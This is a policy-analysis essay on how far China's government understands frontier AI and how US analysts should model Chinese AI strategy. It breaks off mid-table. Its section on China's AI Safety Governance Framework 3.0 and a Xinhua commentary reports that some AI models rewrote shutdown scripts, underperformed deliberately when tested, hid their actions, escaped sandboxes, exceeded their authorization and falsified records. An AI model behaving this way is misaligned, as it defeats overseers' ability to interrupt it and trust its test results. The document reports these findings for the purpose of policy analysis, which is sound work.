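# Whether the Chinese government understands frontier AI progress, and how US policy analysis should model Chinese AI strategy

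## The question and the background it needs

US policy analysts disagree about what China's leaders know and believe about frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including unreleased ones. The leaders are Xi Jinping and a small circle of senior Chinese Communist Party officials, whose private discussions outsiders almost never see. Analysts therefore rely on indirect evidence from speeches, plans, budgets, diplomacy, and the opinions of Chinese scientists and executives.

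US policy still relies on answers to the question. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. It holds that the United States must slow AI development before a system escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so the United States can't. The conclusion depends on the claim that China won't slow down, and Thompson noticed that people who defended US strategy this way often began by saying they were not experts on China.

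Other decisions rest on similar assumptions. The export controls on advanced AI chips that Washington imposed in October 2022 are most useful if Beijing would otherwise use those chips to race to human-level AI. If Beijing had no such plan, the controls might encourage it to adopt one. Calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI", which the newsletter ChinaTalk described as growing louder in early 2025, assume that a rival is running a similar project or soon will be. Beijing might sign an agreement on AI even if its leaders didn't take the dangers seriously. If they expected little from advanced AI, they might sign quickly because they thought they were giving up nothing, then lose interest once their expectations changed.

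### What "understanding" can mean

A government can know what current models do. It can have a view of how fast they are improving and whether the improvement will last. It can expect AI to change the economy or military power within years, on the scale of industrialization. And it can act on that expectation by committing money, chips and people that it would otherwise use elsewhere. None of these guarantees the rest, though people often talk as if any one of them did.

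According to *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), China's leaders before 2022 knew AI mainly as a set of applications, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and industrial automation. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States or even passed it in key areas. This view was fairly accurate for the products then in use, but it didn't account for the trend in language models, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came as a shock.

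The other links are just as unreliable. An official may expect models to keep improving quickly but doubt that hospitals and steelworks will absorb them in under twenty years. Another may expect upheaval soon but do little about it because chips are scarce or because they fear unemployment. Officials can also change their views on one effect of AI without changing them on the others. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI displacing workers has risen sharply in China over two years and has probably reached high-level officials. That fear is compatible with almost any opinion about human-level AI.

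The slang term "AGI-pilled" adds to this confusion. ChinaTalk defined it as the belief that AI surpassing people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is possible and likely to emerge within years rather than decades, which justifies large-scale investment. The term combines expectation and action but leaves out knowledge, so a minister could follow every model release closely without being AGI-pilled.

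That minister would be in informed disagreement, knowing what frontier models can do but expecting slower or smaller effects than US laboratories do. Some prominent Western researchers hold the same view, so holding it does not prove ignorance. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that Americans fit each development into a story about whether human-level AI is close, whereas China's leaders weigh new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". An underinformed leadership lacks accurate facts about the models or the trend, and might well change its mind if it had them. A leadership could also know the facts, expect a great deal from AI and hide that expectation. ChinaTalk presented the question as a debate in which a "Believer" makes this argument, dismissing Beijing's cautious public language as diplomatic rhetoric meant for Americans.

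All three governments could publish the same documents about AI in factories but act differently later. An underinformed government might start racing to build frontier AI within months of one good briefing or frightening demonstration, leaving a US strategy based on its earlier calm outdated. Informed skeptics would probably change course less, because they would already have considered most of the facts. A government hiding its ambitions would still need chips, electricity and engineers, which are harder to conceal than its views.

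### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, from September 2025, sets the threshold at most cognitive tasks. ChinaTalk's threshold, quoted above, is much higher. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has spoken of an AGI able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether a Chinese company is pursuing AGI simply because they use different thresholds. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous because it can also mean general-purpose AI such as large language models.

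Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field, but official American usage has become looser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now puts ordinary work on testing, guidelines and best practices under this heading in *Super intelligence* (2017), a page it last revised in September 2026. An analyst in Beijing who counted appearances of the word in US government documents would misjudge what Washington believes. American analysts of Chinese documents could make the same mistake.

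In recursive self-improvement, AI models write research code, propose and run experiments, and help to train their successors. Each successor is better at this work, so the next round can go faster. If the rounds speed up enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability. Whether they would speed up that much is disputed, because each round also needs computing power and time for experiments, and easy improvements run out. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement without human intervention.

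Much American strategic thinking depends on this loop. If a laboratory six months ahead enters an intelligence explosion first, its lead may grow too large for any rival to close. If progress stays gradual, the rival gets the same abilities six months later, and leadership in factories, robots or electricity supply may matter more. A government's view of recursive self-improvement therefore affects how much it should care about a gap of a few months.

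### Who decides on AI in China

Xi and the Politburo, the Party's body of roughly two dozen senior officials, set the direction in meetings and speeches and leave most of the detail to others. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a fairly new Party body that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was leading in early 2025, ranks above the ministries on science policy. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the national plans. Its New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 set the goal of world leadership by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how that plan prompted American fears of losing a race. The State Council's main current AI policy is AI Plus, which aims to apply AI throughout the economy, government and society.

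Below the State Council, ministries compete for influence over AI policy, and the leading ministry has changed over time. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the Ministry of Science and Technology led after 2017, when the priority was fast development. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took the lead with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After ChatGPT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence because the leadership wanted growth and feared that China had fallen behind. One measure of rank is the order in which agencies sign a regulation. On the generative AI rules of July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration signed first and the planning agency second, ahead of five other bodies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs industrial programs, and the Foreign Ministry handled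 the official AI talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. Singer and Sheehan list the key agencies for the period since early 2025 as "TBD".

Those generative AI rules also show that regulators respond to outside objections. The April 2023 draft required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could achieve. Scholars published objections, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the regulators adopted many of their suggestions. Singer and Sheehan see such episodes as part of a longer cycle, in which the leadership loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. If they are right, Beijing's policy depends partly on how large it believes the gap with the United States is, even if that belief is wrong.

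Local governments turn central slogans into subsidies, research parks and targets. Liaoning Province responded to the central government's AI Plus initiative with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Plans like this are weak evidence about Xi's beliefs, because provincial officials compete for investment and want to look competent to their superiors.

China's models come mostly from private laboratories. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The best known Chinese companies are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026; and Alibaba. Several of their founders say their goal is AGI. The founders don't speak for the Politburo,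 but the state has some control over their companies. Authorities in Zhejiang Province reportedly screen DeepSeek's prospective investors, and some of DeepSeek's staff have reportedly surrendered their passports.

### The frontier in late 2026

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has since measured the gap more closely. It tests each model on a set of tasks, estimates the model's ability and the tasks' difficulty together, and finds the US model of similar ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies this method to a June model, and CAISI (2026) had compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier in April. Two other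 works measure the time gap in cyber skills alone: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.

| Chinese model | Abilities tested | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
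| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months (level of GPT-5.2, December 2025) | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months (level of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The gap in cyber capabilities has narrowed from the six to ten months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025, and some observers think it has almost disappeared. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But preliminary government tests, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI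 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), put K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

The government results deserve more weight, at least where the testers keep their questions private, because developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which had not leaked into training data. A lag of four to eight months is therefore a fair summary for 2026, with cyber toward the lower end. In the latest forecast, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the lag may reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

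Much smaller estimates of the gap also circulate. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top US model 2.7 percent ahead in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Such percentages are differences in score, and they shrink when a test is too easy to separate the models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a task that involved rewriting a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent.

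Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because AI now progresses more in a month than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A six-month lag is therefore seven points at the newer pace, up from three at the older one.

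Nearly all of these comparisons are with models that the public can use. CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro against the best publicly released models, while US developers work with stronger ones that they have not released. Even the released models look weaker to ordinary users, because safeguards make them refuse some requests. CAISI switched off the developers' system-level safeguards when it tested the American models' abilities, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Under those conditions, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, against 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2. A Chinese official who judges American progress by what a subscriber can do sees less than CAISI, and CAISI presumably sees less than the companies' own staff. Chinese laboratories also hold models back. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity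 Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the files that let anyone run the model, because of its hacking skills. The full gap, unreleased models included, is probably wider than the table suggests, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### The rival readings

Analysts have drawn at least five pictures of Beijing from this sort of material.

- Beijing is racing to AGI, and its talk of practical applications misleads only those who take it for the whole strategy; The Wire China published a version of this after the release of Kimi K3.
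- Beijing knows what frontier models can do and is not racing, because it values AI mainly as a tool for industry and growth.
- Beijing has not yet grasped how fast the technology is moving, and would behave differently if it had.
- Beijing expects AGI soon and conceals it, to avoid alarming Washington.
- There is no single Chinese view, and founders who dream of AGI work under officials who want practical results.

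## What Party leaders and official documents say about AI

In 2017 China's government described AI as an industry it meant to lead. By September 2026 a standards body under the guidance of the internet regulator was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The official texts in between come from issuers ranging from Xi to technical committees, and the boldest claims about what AI can already do come mostly from the lower-ranking ones.

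### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan was above all an industrial plan. It set two targets for 2030: world leadership in AI and a core AI industry worth one trillion yuan. It also discussed possible harms, mostly to jobs, privacy, law and social ethics, and called for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). It gave little attention to general systems, meaning those able to do many different kinds of work. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention them.

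Xi's remarks in 2018 were similar. In September he sent a letter to the first World AI Conference in Shanghai, which CCTV's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) quotes. He wrote that AI raised new problems in law, security, employment, ethics and government, and proposed that countries work on them together. In October he spoke at a Politburo study session, where the Party's top leaders hear an expert lecture and the General Secretary gives a speech on the subject. He said AI had a "head goose" effect, pulling other technologies forward as the lead goose pulls its flock. He also asked officials to study and prevent potential risks, but he did not describe AI escaping human control.

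The Politburo first used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* publicly in April 2023, in the summary of a meeting on the economy. The leaders called on the country to "attach importance to" the technology's development (重视通用人工智能发展), build an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. That was the whole statement, and the term's ambiguity makes it hard to tell how much they meant by it. The state-run Economic Daily, quoted by Heide, described it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without mentioning matching or exceeding people.

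The officials carrying out the instruction seem to have taken it to mean large language models. Within weeks the Beijing city government issued two documents about general AI, and most of their measures concerned computing power and training data for companies building large models. The city also wanted more research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means making models do what people intend. So the 2023 sentence is good evidence that the leadership had noticed the new kind of model, but weak evidence that anyone in the Politburo was thinking about human-level AI.

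Xi returned to the subject at another Politburo study session in April 2025. He said AI brought "unprecedented" opportunities for development and risks "never encountered before". He called for self-reliance, especially in advanced chips and basic software, and a strong focus on applications. He also called for safety systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The published summary does not describe the risks or how fast they were growing.

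The State Council's opinions on AI Plus followed in August 2025 and set out six areas of application, according to *2026* (Cowhig 2026), a post on Cowhig's translation blog. The first area is research, including automated research and development, so the drafters expected AI to do some scientific work itself, though they did not present this as AI improving AI. The headline targets are for adoption. New smart devices, agents and similar products were to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and China was to become an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

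The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, later described the logic as a flywheel. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says that innovation drives applications, that applications in turn promote innovation, and that the flywheel needs a built-in "safety core". In this theory of progress, better AI comes from use in factories and offices as well as from larger training runs. A government that holds this theory could care a great deal about AI while paying little attention to who has the best model.

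### The 15th Five-Year Plan

Two documents with more formal authority than a speech took effect in early 2026. The first was a revised Cybersecurity Law, in force from 1 January. Its new Article 20, quoted in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin, 2026), commits the state to supporting basic theory, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and in the same sentence to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The second was the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March to guide policy through 2030.

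The new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. He also noted the plan's military metaphors and its references to winning "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition". The drafters again gave AI Plus a central place, with a call to "deepen and expand" it (深化拓展), a phrase 未来网's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线* (2026) quotes from the Chinese text.

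The plan briefly mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI). Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports in the same forum that the drafters promote multimodal models, agents and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), and that they would even "explore" the development of AGI. "Explore" is more cautious than the "decisive breakthroughs" that the plan calls for in key core technologies. The mention of AGI still has substance, because according to Triolo the drafters also want to explore building ultra-large computing clusters, which a serious attempt at AGI would need.

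The verb "explore" also helps clarify what the plan meant by "general AI", which is ambiguous in Chinese. In 2023 the term could easily have meant chatbots, which Chinese companies were then rushing to build. By March 2026 those companies had been selling general-purpose models for years, so drafters who wanted the country to "explore" general AI presumably meant something that did not exist yet. The plan is therefore better evidence than the 2023 sentence that AGI in the American sense had a small place on Beijing's agenda. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the forum, called official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse", but found it equally telling that there were any.

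### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first appearance at the conference's opening ceremony, according to PTS (2026), Taiwan's public broadcaster. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026) contains the full text, with an official English version.

Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said that innovation in it had entered an "unprecedented" period of activity. The comparison treats AI as very important but also as a familiar kind of technology, since all three precedents are tools that spread through the economy over decades. He then asked the audience how to live with thinking machines, keep algorithmic decisions secure, govern a technology that challenges ethics, and share the benefits.

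Xi answered with four proposals. In the first, on growth, he called AI a "new engine" (新引擎) of the world economy, said it was now moving from the digital world into the physical one, and urged countries to seize the chance with open-source technology and wide application. In the second, on risk, he said AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it that way. He also objected there to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, evidently a reference to US export controls. The other two proposals were about the diversity of civilizations and a global framework for governance, with an important role for the United Nations.

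Two passages concern control over AI. One is the demand that AI remain under human control, which was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi put forward in 2023. The other comes near the end, where he links the speed of AI to the danger of losing control of it. The official English is fluent but loses some of the meaning:

| Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
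| 当机器开始思考 | When machines begin to think | "thinking machines" |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | At all times under human control | "always under human control" |
| 一日千里 | A thousand *li* in a day | "at a staggering speed" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must be improved | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

The last two phrases belong to one sentence built on a repeated "the more" (越): the faster AI develops, the more accurately people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve the safeguards against loss of control. The Chinese therefore ties the need for better safeguards to the pace of the technology, which is close to the argument that Western safety researchers make. That link is lost in the English, where the safeguards simply need constant work.

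Xi did not use the words AGI or superintelligence, and he did not mention AI that improves itself. He also did not say when machines might begin to think or how near loss of control might be. The many figures in the speech are about other subjects: core "smart economy" industries worth more than a trillion yuan, 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

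State media played down the speech's warnings. Xinhua's commentary, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), covers all four proposals but replaces the line about human control with the older and blander "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Both it and a commentary on the website of CCTV, the state broadcaster, omit Xi's words about loss of control. The CCTV commentary responds to Xi's question about thinking machines with the engine metaphor, describing AI as a source of power for upgrading the economy and not a tool for replacing people. An analyst who relied on such summaries would have concluded that Xi had given another speech about growth.

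### The safety framework and loss of control

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is broad. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that a search of the Chinese literature found no definition specific to AI. In ordinary usage, the word covers both a machine that stops following its rules and people who lose the ability to manage it. It could describe a delivery robot that runs into a wall or an AI that takes over the world. Xi's speech does not make clear which he meant. A series of technical documents gives the word a more specific meaning.

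They come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body that works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Administration keeps its influence over AI policy through the committee and the yearly updates of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards.

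Even version 1.0 did not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In version 2.0, a year later, the committee added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first, and adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary on the regulator's website connected that principle with threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in version 2.0 a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

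Unlike these earlier statements, which were all about the future, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, is partly about the present. Its preface credits large models with breakthroughs in planning long tasks, handling long contexts and complex reasoning, and describes a shift from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". It says AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimize autonomously and recursively improve themselves (自我递归提升). It adds that whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control "requires attention and vigilance".

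The preface to this official Chinese document describes recursive self-improvement as a trend that has already emerged. It leaves the outcome open and does not predict an intelligence explosion, give a date, or mention AGI. But officials whose documents describe self-acceleration are almost certainly aware of the idea, which underlies much of American strategy.

The committee also moved some of the danger to a different risk category. The framework sorts risks into three kinds: those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and "derivative" risks to society, which include AI escaping human control. Version 3.0 adds "behavior deviating from expectations" to the inherent risks of models, alongside ordinary faults such as made-up answers. The framework says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization,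 and get around security measures. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's commands.

A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script to keep working. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems while trying to raise their test scores. The drafters conclude that such behavior raises doubts about whether people can interrupt these systems and whether safety tests can be trusted.

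Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have their own risk category and a nine-page appendix in the Chinese text. One entry describes an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate goal, decides on its own to attack a computer system and does so. In May, the regulator and other bodies had already issued agent guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave the final decision on an agent's autonomous actions with the user, according to The Straits Times.

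The framework explicitly draws on Xi's remarks. It opens with his July sentence about an unprecedented period of innovation, is presented as a search for answers to his four questions, and repeats his words about human control under the principle of preventing loss of control. Xi's general language therefore now has an official technical interpretation, which covers deception and escape by AI systems as well as malfunctioning robots.

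The framework has limits as evidence of policy. It is guidance, not binding law, as a host and a law professor discussed in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), though the professor, Wen Yuheng, expected regulators to use it as a yardstick for companies. The framework calls the promotion of innovation the "first task" (第一要务). On catastrophic risks, it calls for research toward shared international norms. It also lists among the inherent risks "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, a few pages after models that deceive their testers. US trade policy and disobedient AI fit more naturally into one list of risks in Chinese, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security.

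CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a summary from the same week, gave television viewers a milder version. It covers contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components, testing and the duties of companies, but leaves out loss of control and self-improvement. Wen was more direct in the interview. He spoke of a major leap in capability and said the move from answering questions to carrying out tasks came at the end of 2025.

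### Chen Yixin's essay and the charge of "fearmongering"

On 13 September, the day before the framework appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine linked to the internet regulator. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence service. His stated purpose, as Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) summarizes it, was to carry out the Five-Year Plan's instructions on modernizing national security and to prevent AI risks. He wrote that AI was entering every part of society with unprecedented speed, breadth and depth, and he named six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives in Chinese:

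1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to produce rumors cheaply and in bulk, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
2. Cyberattack. AI is making it much easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, and endangers China's critical infrastructure.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies collect data with AI tools, and Chinese users hand over sensitive information to foreign AI products.
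4. Monopoly. "Relevant countries" restrict chips and technology in the name of national security.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions strain a legal system that often lags behind the technology.
6. War. Military advantage will go to whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely.

The second item is the best evidence of what Chen knows. He wrote that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which flaws are found on an industrial scale, attack and defense become fully automatic, and AI fights AI. He also wrote that some states and organizations can find flaws quickly and in bulk, link them into attack paths automatically, and complete complex hacking tasks. These statements suggest that the minister thinks of AI as more than facial recognition. He also cited up-to-date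 figures for China, including more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026 and more than 140 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) a day.

Under each of his six headings, the danger comes from foreign governments, criminals, careless users or bad institutions. None concerns an AI that acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Catherine Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column for Singapore's Straits Times, observed that the essay does not mention human extinction and that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart. Puel, in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), similarly concluded from Chen's text that Chinese leaders and technology executives had kept quiet about runaway AI, and that the Party worried mainly about its own political control.

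That fits Chen, whose ministry exists to protect the Party from enemies, but it fits the wider record less well. Xi had spoken of preventing loss of control two months before Chen's essay, and the committee's passage on self-acceleration appeared the day after it. Chen may have focused on spies and hackers, and the standards committee on defects, because those are their respective responsibilities.

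Over the same days, China dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower frontier development, with rare support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Anthropic researchers had also warned that AI might escape control and even cause human extinction. The state newspaper Global Times attacked the call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

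Beijing seems to be objecting to the motive and the remedy rather than denying the danger, since in the same week TC260 published a list of models that had deceived their testers and broken into outside systems. When the leading American companies call for slowing frontier AI development, it looks to Beijing like a proposal to lock in their lead. Someone can reject the proposal for that reason and still accept most of the facts behind it.

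*AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary carried by Xinhua on 28 October, takes nearly that position. In it, Hu Naying, a safety specialist at CAICT, described frontier models that had entered real systems during tests, created false identities and altered records of what they had done. In CAICT's own tests to reproduce such behavior, some frontier models exceeded their authorization and attacked real systems under particular conditions. Hu wrote that the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious, but did show a gap between what AI could do and the constraints on it. Hu also wrote that there was still time before the risk spread widely. Hu wanted independent testing before the release of highly autonomous models, and new tests after major updates or when a model received more permissions.

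### What the texts establish

Much of the official language has not changed since 2017. The 2017 plan uses the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", and Xi used the same three words in Shanghai in 2026. He also called there for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had to the Politburo in April 2025. Growth comes first throughout, and development and security nearly always appear together. In the 2026 speech, Xi described AI as a "thousand-*li* horse" (千里马) that must run both fast and steadily, and CCTV's commentators added that rules are its reins.

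The 2017 plan warns that AI could disrupt employment and ethics, as any powerful new technology might. The 2026 framework locates the danger in AI's own behavior, describing systems that evade shutdown, hide their abilities and break into computers to get a better score. The change was gradual. In 2024 the committee had imagined a contest for control, and by 2026 it could point to things that had happened. "Controllable" used to be a routine adjective, but it now refers to a problem that the framework describes in some detail.

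By September 2026, parts of the Chinese state had a fairly accurate picture of frontier AI. People who wrote for the state knew about long autonomous tasks, models that behave differently when tested, Mythos-class hacking and the idea of AI improving AI. It is no longer plausible to describe the institutions that produced these texts as ignorant of the frontier. There is less evidence about Xi himself, but it shows that he was willing to tell an international audience that AI was advancing very fast and that people might lose control of it.

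The documents give almost no indication of when human-level AI might arrive, and all of them are compatible with expecting it in 2028 or in 2050. Their dates concern market size, adoption and China's rank in the world: 2027 and 2030 for the spread of agents and devices, 2030 for world leadership, and 2035 for an intelligent society. American executives are much more explicit about timing. Costigan, writing for DigiChina, cites Altman, who in February 2026 called AGI "a near-term thing", and Amodei, who in January expected an equivalent within 12 to 24 months. The closest Chinese counterpart is the word "already" in the framework's preface, but it refers to a trend, not to the arrival of human-level AI.

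## How far official words are evidence of belief

In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, Victor (2024), a former senior China analyst at the US Department of Defense, describes China as a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. Public texts are plentiful, but officials write them to instruct subordinates or win over foreign governments, and only incidentally to record what anyone believes.

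### How analysts read a Party text

Analysts first consider a source's rank, and call it authoritative if someone at a known level of the Party or state had to approve its wording. Xi's speeches and summaries of Politburo meetings rank near the top. In People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, an unsigned editorial outranks an article by "this paper's commentator", which outranks an opinion piece by a named professor. The editors also use pen names with known meanings. Zhong Sheng, for example, sounds like "voice of China" and marks the paper's own view on foreign affairs. The tabloid Global Times has more freedom and is less authoritative.

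The rank of a statement shows who approved it, but those people may not know the subject well. The standards committee behind the AI safety framework ranks far below Xi, yet its drafters wrote about deceptive models in much more detail than he has. Analysts should use the committee's framework to judge what the Chinese state understands and Xi's statements to judge what the leadership will endorse.

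The wording is the next thing to check, because officials copy approved formulas, called *tifa* (提法), character for character. A changed formula therefore attracts attention, though the change may be very small. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) explains that Chinese policymakers often avoid advertising an abrupt turn. They may present a restriction as an "optimization", or bury a reversal in a routine list of old documents. The government abandoned Zero-COVID in December 2022 through a notice on "further optimizing" existing measures, and justified the change by appealing to growth and social stability.

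Not every repeated phrase is a formula, though. Xi said in July 2026 that AI was advancing "a thousand *li* in a day". A People's Daily commentator had used the same four characters to describe AI that January, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), an interview about superintelligence. The phrase is an everyday idiom, so the match is not evidence of a formula.

Officials who must carry out a short statement from the top leadership also need it explained, so analysts wait for the state media commentaries, ministry calls for projects and provincial plans that follow. After the Politburo's 2023 sentence on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the industry ministry made the subject a focus of a funding round. ChinaTalk recounts that the ministry grouped it with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and that the projects aimed at data centers with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. American companies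 were by then building clusters of 100,000. The ministry did not treat the sentence as an order to build human-level AI, whatever the Politburo had meant by it.

When lower-level bodies repeat an official phrase, that is good evidence that an instruction went out but poor evidence of belief, because local officials repeat slogans they don't understand or privately think foolish. A phrase that nobody lower down repeats may have been one drafter's idea.

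Finally, analysts consider a text's intended readers. Party members act on what they read in Party journals, so the leadership harms itself if it misleads them about its priorities. Misleading a foreign audience does not harm it in this way and may even help it. Many statements address both audiences, including the most discussed Chinese sentence on AI in 2026.

### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

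*Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth") is the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. Readers generally treat what appears there as a political guideline for the Party, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the journal published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), whose title means "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance". A few lines in it concern human survival:

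| Chinese | Close translation |
|---|---|
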